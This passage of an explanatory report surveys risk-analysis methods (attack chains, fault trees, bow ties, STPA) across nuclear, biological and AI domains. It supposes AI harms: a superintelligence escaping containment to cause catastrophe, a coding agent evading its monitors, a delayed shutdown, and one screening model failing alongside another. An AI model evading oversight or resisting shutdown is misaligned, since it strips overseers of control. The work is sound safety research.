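| Recruit people | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acquire what the attack needs | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Prepare the attack | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Avoid detection | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Carry out the attack | 0.5 | 0.015 |

Each attempt has a 1.5 per cent chance of success. With ten attempts a year and 200 deaths per success, the expected harm is 10 × 0.015 × 200, or 30 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in most years nobody would die.

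If the ten attempts in a year are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.985 to the tenth power, or about 0.86. The chance of at least one success that year is therefore about 14 per cent.

If a new tool doubles the number of attempts to twenty and the chance of avoiding detection to 0.6, each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year rises to about 46 per cent, whereas either change alone would have raised it to about 26 per cent. Expected harm quadruples to 120 deaths a year. The chance of at least one success rises less than fourfold because more years have two or more successes.

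The same formula helps analysts judge which stage matters most. Doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the result, but this is possible only at a difficult stage, where attackers fail at least half the time. If they already succeed at a stage nine times out of ten, help that made success certain would raise the result by only a ninth. A test showing that an AI model is very good at an easy stage is therefore weak evidence that the model greatly increases risk.

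The attempts may not be independent either. If all ten groups rely on the same AI model to avoid detection, and its method works either for everyone or for no one, their successes would tend to fall in the same years. There would be more years without an attack and more years with several. At the extreme, if all ten attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success in a year falls to 1.5 per cent, but a year with any success would have ten attacks. The expected harm would still be 30 deaths a year.

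### When stages depend on one another

Suppose half of all groups could get through one stage and half could get through another. If success at the two stages is independent, a quarter of the groups will get through both (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). But if the same groups succeed at both, perhaps because they have better scientists, half will get through both.

Dependence between stages can also make an attack less likely. A large group may find it easier to prepare an attack but harder to keep it secret. If half of all groups could prepare an attack and only the other half could hide one, no group would get through both stages.

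Analysts can account for dependence between stages by using conditional probabilities, as they can with intent, capability and opportunity. If half of all groups succeed at each stage, a group that succeeds at the first has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the second when the stages are independent, 1 when the same groups succeed at both, and 0 when different groups do.

Multiplying average probabilities can also give the wrong answer when analysts are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be very useful to attackers or hardly useful at all. If it is useful, the probability of success at each of two stages is 0.9, and if not, it is 0.1. Because the stages are either both easy or both hard, the overall probability of succeeding at both is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 0.41. Multiplying the average probability for each stage, 0.5, gives only 0.25.

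Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of link likely for AI because an AI model's abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at others. Yet they found that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, and Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates of AI risk also tend not to account for dependence.

One reason is the amount of work. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* uncertain quantities, so five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45. Modelling every dependence between the parts of a ten-part chain would therefore require 45 correlations, most with little or no data behind them. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to use fewer parts. Analysts can also add the shared cause to the model, much as the reactor tree includes a branch for electric power. They could estimate the whole chain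 once for a useful AI model and once for a useless one, then average the results.

### Do long chains make estimates too low or too high?

Multiplying many guesses can easily make a disaster look too unlikely. Suppose a group has a 0.5 chance of getting through one broad stage, and an analyst splits that stage into five steps. Each step needs a probability of about 0.87 to keep the total at 0.5. If the analyst thinks each step looks fairly difficult and guesses 0.7, the estimate for the whole stage falls to about 0.17, a third of the correct figure.

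Analysts are especially likely to guess too low if they forget that each probability depends on earlier success. A group that has already completed four difficult steps is probably more capable than average, so it has a better chance at the fifth. Attackers may also be able to retry a step. If each try has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of two independent tries succeeds is 0.51. Multiplying probabilities can give badly wrong results when analysts don't account for what the steps have in common, as happened with the reactor estimates of the mid-1960s.

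Breaking a scenario into stages is useful because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. "Criminals use an AI model to cut off a city's power" must be at least as likely as "criminals use an AI model to trick an engineer and cut off a city's power during a heatwave", because every case of the second is also a case of the first. But the second is easier to picture, and people may judge it more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Giving each step a probability makes the analyst notice how many things have to go right for the attacker.

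A single vivid path can also draw attention away from other routes to the same harm. If five routes each contributed equally to the expected harm, an analyst who studied only one would find a fifth of the total. A workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts suggested that many current AI risk methods may give only a lower bound for this reason. But an analyst who guesses too high at each step of a vivid scenario could still get a figure above the true total.

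A partial model can still help a company decide which safeguard would best block a known route. The model is much weaker evidence that an AI system is safe, because the main danger may come from a route that nobody has modelled.

The experts at the workshop also doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, since the result may look more precise than it is. Splitting a stage makes sense when there is separate evidence about its parts, such as a test of one detector or a trial of one skill. Otherwise, a single estimate for the whole stage is usually safer. An analyst who does split a stage can also ask experts for its overall probability and compare that with the product of the steps' probabilities. A large gap means that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

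## How do analysts find the combinations of failures that matter?

Analysts build a fault tree by starting from the outcome they want to avoid and working backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Event trees run forwards from a first event. According to the reliability engineer Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, to study the safety of the Minuteman nuclear missile's launch control system. Boeing improved the method, and the Reactor Safety Study team extended it.

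NASA was slower to adopt fault tree analysis. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that it discouraged the agency from using numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to fault trees sooner, after Three Mile Island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* of 1981 became the leading technical guide.

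### Gates and minimal cut sets

The outcome at the top of the tree is called the top event. The gates below it show how failures combine. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the event above, while at an AND gate all of them must happen. The tree ends in basic events, which are failures the analyst does not break down further.

Suppose an invented plant has two cooling lines, each with its own pump, and both lines draw water from the same tank. The top event is the loss of all cooling. One line stops if pump A fails or tank C runs dry, and the other stops if pump B fails or tank C runs dry. Both lines must stop, so:

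Cooling lost = (A or C) and (B or C)

The rules of logic reduce this to a simpler form:

Cooling lost = (A and B) or C

A cut set is any group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. The minimal cut sets here are A and B together, and C alone. A and C together would also stop the cooling, but they are not a minimal cut set, because C alone would stop it.

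Suppose each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing in a year and the tank has a 0.0001 chance of running dry. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding the tank brings the chance of losing both lines to about 0.0002. An analyst who multiplied the chances of losing each line in the original diagram would get about 0.0001, half the correct figure, because that calculation treats the lines as independent even though both rely on the tank.

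Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities. A set with only one event, such as the tank failing, is a single point of failure, and engineers can look for those first.

### Shared causes

Now suppose the pumps are in the same room, and there is a 0.001 chance each year of a flood that would stop both. The flood is a third minimal cut set, and it raises the total probability of failure from about 0.0002 to about 0.0012. It is a tenth as likely as the failure of either pump, but it accounts for five-sixths of the risk.

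An engineer who didn't know about the flood might spend money on the wrong fix. Making pump A ten times more reliable would only reduce the total from 0.0012 to about 0.0011, and adding a third pump in the same room would do no better. Moving one pump out of the water's reach would bring the total back to about 0.0002.

Analysts can easily miss shared causes of failure because these often lie outside the equipment in the diagram. For example, two parts may depend on the same maintenance crew, software or supplier. AI developers face a similar problem when they use one model to screen another's answers. If the two models have similar training, a prompt that makes one fail may make the other fail too. Testing each model separately would not show how often they fail together.

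### Attack trees

An attack tree has the same gates, but its top event is an attacker's goal. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Suppose a student wants to see an exam paper early. He can steal it by getting into an office and opening a cabinet, or he can bribe a member of staff. The two steps of the theft go under an AND gate, and theft and bribery go under an OR gate.

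Analysts can give each step a cost instead of a probability. Costs add up at an AND gate, while at an OR gate the attacker takes the cheapest route. If getting into the office costs £200, opening the cabinet £300 and the bribe £900, the student's cheapest route is to break in for £500. If the school buys a cabinet that costs £2,000 to open, he will switch to bribery and pay £900. The school therefore gains nothing by raising the cost of opening the cabinet above £700, the point at which both routes cost the same.

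Probabilities also combine differently when a person chooses which method to try. Suppose theft would succeed 30 per cent of the time and bribery 20 per cent. A student who can make only one attempt has at best a 30 per cent chance of success. He has a 44 per cent chance only if he can try both and the results are independent. This question does not arise in an ordinary fault tree, because nobody chooses which pump will fail.

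### A fault tree of nuclear war

The same researchers have used fault trees for both nuclear war and AI. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. The top event in its fault tree excludes deliberate first strikes and launches that leaders did not order.

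The tree is based on American procedures. When one sensor system picks up a possible missile, officers hold a "missile display conference" and check the signal. If a second type of sensor supports it, they hold a "threat assessment conference". If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

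The tree has one branch for periods of low tension and another for crises, joined by an OR gate. In each branch, a launch requires a serious false alarm, its promotion to the highest level, and a decision to fire. The alarm may come from the usual kinds of error or from a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor system can also be enough if officers cannot resolve it in time.

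Splitting the tree like this is one way to handle a shared cause. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in a crisis both countries would act on weaker evidence, and they allowed for leaders being more willing to believe a warning. A single tree with average probabilities would have hidden that these dangers increase together.

They turned the tree into a formula for the yearly rate of mistaken launches, *x*:

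x = x₁ × (p₁₁ × p₁₂ × …) + x₂ × (p₂₁ × p₂₂ × …) + …

Here *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the yearly rates of different kinds of alarm, and each *p* is the probability of another condition required for a launch. The OR gates become sums and the AND gates become products. If alarms arrive randomly at a constant rate, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

Some of the inputs came from records. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 0.06, with 0.02 most likely, which amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in fifty years.

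The probability that a leader would launch was much harder to estimate, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. For an event that had never happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the record, which gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had reached the highest level, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995, so *n* was 1 and the average launch probability was one in three. That figure depends far more on the starting assumption than on evidence about leaders, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the paper's most obvious weakness.

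A computer then drew 10,000 sets of inputs from the ranges. In the June 2013 preprint, the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war has a median of 0.009 and a mean of 0.02. The 90 per cent range is 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold spread. The median falls to 0.003 on the assumption that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods.

Barrett and colleagues also used the model to compare remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median would fall from 0.009 to 0.003. It would fall to 0.005 if only one country did so, or if both countries instead kept their forces at a lower state of alert half the time. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the totals, because an error in an input such as the chance of a crisis affects every option. But they still depend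 on the tree containing the right failures. A country that expected distant submarines might also be more vulnerable to a surprise attack from close by.

The estimation method can distort such comparisons. In the model, halving the rate of false alarms does not halve the risk, because fewer past alarms also mean fewer known cases of officers stopping one from going further. The formula therefore gives each alarm a higher chance of being escalated. In reality, better sensors would not make officers more likely to escalate an alarm.

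Barrett and colleagues pointed out other gaps. The alarm data were thirty years old, and they had to assume that Russian systems behaved much like American ones. They treated the uncertain inputs as uncorrelated, apart from the conditions built into the tree. They thought some of their inputs were too high, but that the total might still be too low because the tree omits many ways to fail. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

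RAND later published simple fault trees for three pathways to inadvertent nuclear conflict. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) widened the analysis to 14 interrelated scenarios.

### A fault tree of superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an event with no historical record. They define superintelligence as AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. It becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

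Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. Three concern how an AI gains power: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds a seed AI, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three concern what the AI does with that power: human attempts to make its goals safe fail, it does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. Because an AND gate joins the six, preventing any one would prevent the catastrophe. Some may be hard to prevent, though. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with that much power.

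The tree branches widely below these conditions. A seed AI might have a new design or copy a human brain, and copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum divided the failure to make an AI's goals safe into 30 basic events, one for each combination of three approaches to safety, five kinds of failure and two phases of development. They also marked where people could intervene, for example through boards that review risky research.

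They put no probabilities in the tree because many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In some places they also did not know the logic. They labelled the gate joining four safety measures "AND/OR?" because they could not say whether one measure would be enough or all four were necessary. These were measures that developers might build into a seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and keeping those goals stable.

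This uncertainty can matter more than uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose each of the four measures has a 0.1 chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, safety is lost only when all four fail, and the chance of that is 0.0001. If all four are necessary, safety is lost when any one fails, and the chance of that is about 0.34. The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even if the failure probabilities are known exactly. Barrett and Baum suggested giving a probability to each version of the logic, which would at least make the disagreement explicit.

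Even where the paper does not mark a gate as uncertain, the logic is hard to state. In one sentence, the paper says that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next, it says that both must fail. If each failure had a probability of 0.5 and the two were independent, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 on the first reading and 0.25 on the second.

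The six main conditions are probably not independent either. Barrett and Baum noted that building a seed AI earlier could make its growth slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe. A rushed developer might also neglect both containment and safe goals, much as the flood stops both pumps.

Barrett and Baum argued that even a tree without numbers helps people communicate, identify what to monitor and see where to intervene. That seems right, but a company choosing between two safeguards would need at least a rough idea of how much each reduces the risk. Jackson and colleagues found that structured descriptions of AI catastrophe are generally difficult to use for ranking safeguards or setting risk thresholds.

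### Laboratory accidents

Laboratory accidents lie between the two cases. Some of the equipment has known failure rates, but there is much less evidence on how often people make mistakes. The American consultancy Gryphon Scientific made fault trees for laboratory incidents for a 2016 government study of "gain-of-function" research on influenza and coronaviruses, and set them out in its *Supplemental Information* (2024). Gryphon gave many of the basic events a range of probabilities, using a logarithmic scale when a range spanned more than a factor of ten.

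Two of Gryphon's analysts later reported in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) that human error dominated the results. In one scenario, pathogens escape through the air if an exhaust fan fails and someone responds wrongly to the alarm. They estimated that the person was about thirty times more likely to make a mistake than the fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of human-error measurements taken directly from biological laboratories, a study of bite injuries to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of their other error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but they lacked the data to estimate it and could only report how risky some kinds of work were relative to others.

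In an earlier case, a revised assessment lowered the estimated risk more than 600-fold. The US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Kansas for dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. Its first assessment implied about a 70 per cent chance that a virus would escape and cause an infection over the laboratory's 50-year life, or about 2.4 per cent a year. The revised assessment, in 2012, put the 50-year figure at 0.11 per cent.

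A National Research Council committee did not believe the new figure. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* recounts that the committee blamed optimistic rates of human error, underestimates of how much infectious material could escape, and poor treatment of dependence between failures. The Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) also criticised the use of medians where the calculation needed means. The two can differ by orders of magnitude when a few very bad values are possible. The Council still judged the new assessment a substantial improvement on the old one, so better methods do not guarantee a believable total.

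The committee also noticed that the diagrams the department called fault trees were event trees, like the one in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

### The bow tie

A bow tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, the knot. The fault tree, on the left, traces the event's causes, and the event tree, on the right, traces its consequences. Analysts then mark barriers on the left that make the event less likely and barriers on the right that limit the harm if it happens.

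| Field | Central event | Barriers before | Barriers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Leaders receive a confident but false report of an attack | Checks by a second type of sensor | More time to decide; refusal to launch without proof |
| Biological | A pathogen leaves a laboratory | Air filters; staff training | Prompt reporting; isolation; vaccines |
| AI | A thief copies a model's weights | Access controls; network monitoring | Stronger defences at likely targets; police work |

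The choice of central event decides what counts as prevention. If the central event in the AI example were an attack on a power grid, stronger grid defences would count as prevention and move from the right side of the diagram to the left. If a company places the central event at the edge of its own responsibility, others may be responsible for most of the barriers after it.

In layers of protection analysis, analysts set a tolerable frequency for an accident and then calculate whether such barriers achieve it. *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method* describes its use in high-containment laboratories, for accidents such as a loss of the air pressure differences that keep pathogens inside. Suppose the pressure fails once in ten years and two independent barriers each fail one time in 100. A release would then occur about once in 100,000 years. But if a power cut also disabled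 both barriers in one of every 1,000 pressure failures, a release would occur about once in 9,000 years.

### Barriers that work against several hazards

Bow ties usually deal with one central event. Some researchers have applied the idea of successive barriers to every kind of global catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. Extinction requires all three to fail:

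P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global, given a catastrophe) × P(nobody recovers, given a global catastrophe)

If each of the three probabilities were 0.1, the combined probability would be 1 in 1,000, and halving any of them would halve it. A cheap improvement to a neglected layer can therefore reduce the risk as much as an expensive improvement to a layer that already receives most of the money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three layers.

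They also warn about shared causes that weaken several layers at once, such as bad global governance. If bad governance doubled each of the three probabilities to 0.2, their product would rise eightfold, to 8 in 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues match remedies to risks by classifying how each risk gets past each layer of defence. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus that eventually killed everyone, the origin would be "malicious" and the growth "cascading", because the virus spreads through many small steps. A nuclear war that began with a faulty system would be an "accident" at the prevention stage. The two risks need different kinds of prevention, but isolated communities with stored food might improve the odds of survival in both.

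*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) starts from what a catastrophe would damage. It classifies scenarios by the critical system affected (such as food or health), the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Its table covers eight scenarios, including nuclear war, an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI.

The table shows overlaps that separate fault trees would hide. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all reduce sunlight enough to ruin harvests. Ways of producing food with little sunlight would therefore help against all three, and a study of only one of these disasters might undervalue them. The classification does not show how likely any scenario is, though, so an overlap is a reason to investigate a remedy but does not prove that it is worth funding.

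Avin and colleagues left failures of prevention out of the table because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones. A natural pandemic might become a catastrophe because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory released the pathogen by accident. That accident might result from one person's carelessness, an understaffed institution or weak international supervision. At that level of detail, analysts need something like a fault tree for each scenario. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two classifications as complementary, partly because natural and engineered pandemics may damage the same systems but call for different policies.

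### What the tree leaves out

A fault tree contains only the failures that the analysts who drew it thought of. A computer can find every minimal cut set in the diagram, but not those that depend on a missing event. In the cooling example, an analyst who hadn't thought of the flood would report a risk of 0.0002, which would be calculated correctly but would leave out the risk from the flood.

Barrett and Baum added "other" branches at several points in the superintelligence tree, much like the "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's table, but there is little evidence for estimating the probabilities of these branches. People may also be poor at noticing what is missing from a tree. Psychologists have tested this with fault trees, and a later section covers their results.

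Records of past failures can fill part of the gap. Wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time have all set off false alarms of nuclear attack, and few analysts would have listed all of these in advance. Barrett and colleagues used the total rate of alarms from every cause, so they did not need such a list. This method works only for kinds of failure that have already occurred often enough to count, so it could not reveal a new route to war or a cause that would disable several safeguards for the first time.

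Near misses can reveal such combinations before they cause a disaster. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had almost crashed for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. American regulators then set up a system through which crews could report mistakes without blame. Ritterson and Casagrande called for a similar system for biological laboratories. Analysts could use the reports to estimate error rates and add branches they had missed.

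## How do analysts find dangers when no part has failed?

A fault tree traces a disaster back to the failures that caused it. But a system can also cause a disaster when every part works as its designers specified, because the specifications are incompatible.

In an invented example, a process at a plant becomes dangerous if it stays outside its safe range for more than 12 minutes. A sensor sounds an alarm within two minutes. The duty officer then has up to ten minutes to telephone a colleague and confirm that the alarm is real. Once she orders a stop, the process takes another three minutes to return to its safe range. The whole response can therefore take 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 minutes, three minutes over the limit, even though the sensor, the officer and the stop mechanism have all met their specifications.

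The company had a good reason to require the call. If the sensor gives one false alarm a week and the process leaves its safe range once in ten years, about 520 of every 521 alarms are false. Officers learn to distrust the alarm, and managers want to avoid the cost of needless stops.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangers that arise when no part has failed. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas published its standard handbook in 2018. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, in which someone or something has to keep a process within limits and needs the right information in time to do so.

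### The four steps of STPA

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries to people near the plant. They then describe the states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the handbook calls such a state a "hazard", a word that usually means a source of harm. In the invented plant, the hazard is the process staying out of range for more than 12 minutes. Analysts reverse this to get a rule that the process must never stay out of range that long.

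The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down represent commands, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. In the plant, a manager sets the rules for the duty officer, who can stop the process. The officer gets readings from the sensor and reports to the manager. Suppose officers report every needless stop and its cost, but nobody reports how long they take to respond to alarms. The diagram would show that the manager learns what needless stops cost but not whether officers might stop the process too late.

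In the third step, analysts check each command for four ways it could be unsafe. They call the unsafe cases they find "unsafe control actions".

| How the command could be unsafe | "Stop the process" in the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Not given | The officer silences a real alarm without checking it |
| Given wrongly | The officer stops a safe process, and the sudden stop creates a new danger |
| Given at the wrong time | The officer orders the stop 12 minutes after the process left its safe range |
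| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The officer restarts the process before it is back in its safe range |

Doing nothing can also be an unsafe control action. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of an official who can overturn a computer's mistaken recommendation but trusts the computer too much to do so, and a citizen loses a benefit as a result.

In the fourth step, analysts write scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. Equipment may break, a rule may be wrong, or the person in control may misunderstand what is happening. In the plant, the officer gives the order late because she assumes the alarm is false, the rules allow her ten minutes, and the manager has never seen the response times. Adding a different type of sensor could help her recognise false alarms, and limiting the call to five minutes would shorten the whole response to ten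 minutes. A spare sensor of the same type would not help, because the first one worked.

The same case could occur in all three fields:

| Field | Process | Alarm | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Cooling a reactor | The flow of water is low | Shut down the reactor |
| Biological | Keeping air pressure low enough to hold pathogens inside a laboratory | The pressure difference is lost | Clear and seal the room |
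| AI | An AI agent changing a company's code | A monitor flags suspicious activity | Halt the agent |

Ritterson and Casagrande estimated how likely someone was to respond wrongly to a laboratory's fan alarm. An analyst using STPA would ask why a trained person might make that mistake, for example because the alarm had sounded too often or because the instructions suited a different fault. The trials of STPA on nuclear and AI systems are only indirect evidence of how well this would work in a laboratory.

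### Going part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that engineers have used on the space shuttle and on American nuclear plants. Analysts list the ways each part of a system, or each step of a process, could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scoring, in which analysts rate how severe each failure's effect would be, how likely the failure is, and how hard it would be to detect, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

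Suppose an analyst applies FMEA to the plant's sensor. She might score a missed alarm, when the sensor stays silent though the process is out of range, 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 126. She might score a false alarm 2, 9 and 1, which multiply to 18, because it is frequent but does little direct harm and is easy to detect. She would then work on the missed alarm first. But officers came to distrust the sensor because of its false alarms, and the company began requiring a call for the same reason.

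A careful analyst using FMEA could include the loss of trust among the effects of a false alarm and give it a higher score, but going part by part does not prompt her to look for it. FMEA is better suited to equipment that breaks in known ways. It also ranks failures, which STPA does not, although multiplying scores can put them in the wrong order, as it can with groups of attackers.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear security

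Nuclear engineers are interested in STPA partly because of digital controls. Software can follow its specification exactly and still give a dangerous command if the specification is wrong. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes a project to find out whether staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could learn the method. Fifty-nine of them attended seminars and workshops.

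The participants analysed real control systems whose original designers and reviewers had missed flaws that later led to incidents. Nobody told the participants about the flaws until they had finished. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results.

This is encouraging, but Thomas ran the sessions and co-wrote the STPA handbook. Every test system had a flaw that standard methods had already missed, so the exercise could not show how often STPA misses flaws that those methods catch. No group analysed the same systems with another method, although other researchers have compared the methods in controlled experiments. Participants could also ask an STPA expert for help, which a team using the method alone could not.

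The staff thought STPA would complement probabilistic risk assessment, which usually represents a plant in a typical state and treats software very simply. They were more doubtful about relying on STPA alone. A company might argue, for instance, that it did not need a backup system of a different design because STPA had identified every significant danger. The staff said the NRC had too little experience with the method to evaluate such a claim, and no criteria for judging the analysts' competence.

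In nuclear security, dangers can also arise between teams that each do their job well. For example, keeping a shipment's route secret makes the shipment harder to attack, but may leave local fire crews unprepared for an accident. In *System Theoretic Frameworks for Mitigating Risk Complexity in the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017), Williams, Osborn and colleagues at Sandia used STPA and a form of probabilistic risk assessment to examine safety, security and safeguards (the checks that nobody diverts material to weapons) together in the transport of spent reactor fuel. The research team itself concluded that these risks depend on one another, and that analysts can miss the connections when they assess each separately (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017).

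Analysts can also use STPA to decide which parts of a nuclear plant need guarding. They usually base this decision on fault trees from earlier safety studies, but Sandt, Williams and Aldemir point out in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications* that such studies may not exist for new reactor designs. In a 2022 case study, Sandt and Williams used unsafe control actions to expand the fault trees. Analysts can therefore use STPA to identify possible events and fault trees to show how those events combine.

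### AI products and AI companies

Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system for artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

When applied to preparing training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Many overlapped. Both methods showed that a filter for removing foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, a problem the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, in which case a filter that worked perfectly could still leave harmful material in the data.

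Rismani and colleagues judged for themselves which findings were new, and they called the work a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The same lead researcher carried out both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other.

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. Other researchers had already sketched an argument that such an agent could be safe. His analysis added causes of harm in the organisation around the agent, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown and security staff without the authority to insist on one. Mylius himself judged that the sketch lacked these causes, and he acknowledged that it was not meant to be complete and that other systematic methods might have found them too.

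In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. One unsafe control action they identified is giving the command to halt the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. Staff might recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. As in the invented plant, every part could work and the response would still be too slow.

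They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's restrictions and remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, while the same few reviewers check more and more code. Each change might seem reasonable, but they all weaken control at once. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

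Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing an AI model alone would not reveal such dangers, because they come from the organisation around it. That seems right, but the researchers had no data from inside a company and could not confirm that any of these dangers occur in practice.

### Probabilities, long lists and the diagram

STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without such estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. A company that has found fifty ways for a command to go wrong, but can fix only ten, needs some idea of which matter most.

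Mylius replies that expert judgement without numbers may be the best available method when data are sparse and an event has no precedent. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because estimates based only on public information would look more precise than they were. Both give fair reasons for leaving out numbers, but those reasons don't help the company choose.

It is better to use STPA to find scenarios and another method to estimate their likelihood. In the invented plant, the response is too slow whenever the call lasts more than seven minutes. If that happens with half of all alarms, and a real danger arises once in ten years, the company should expect a harmful delay about once in 20 years. Sandia National Laboratories and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, developed HAZCADS, a method that combines STPA with probabilistic risk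 assessment. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with STPA-Informed Fault Trees* (Williams and Clark, 2019) combines the two for digital controls. Analysts still need good evidence to produce reliable probabilities this way.

The lists can also become very long. Rismani and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions for data preparation from only four commands. At that rate, a system with 40 commands would produce 220 unsafe actions, and three scenarios for each would make 660. Mylius suggests concentrating on the unsafe actions that could lead to the worst losses. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers found defects in five months of part-time work. Correcting those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to a report that Thomas co-wrote.

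AI models can help write the scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest scenarios and a second to group them, but warned that this could skew which scenarios people consider. Models also reduce the work of producing a long list of scenarios, but they don't make the list easier to act on.

The most serious objection to STPA is that it depends on the control diagram. If an analyst leaves the manager out of the plant's diagram, nobody may ask why the company requires the call. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. One said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire AI system. Others worried that a diagram of commands and feedback would misrepresent how a system affects society. Participants wanted concrete evidence that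 STPA worked before trying it. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) were also cautious. They "recommended" bow ties but only "encouraged" the use of STPA.

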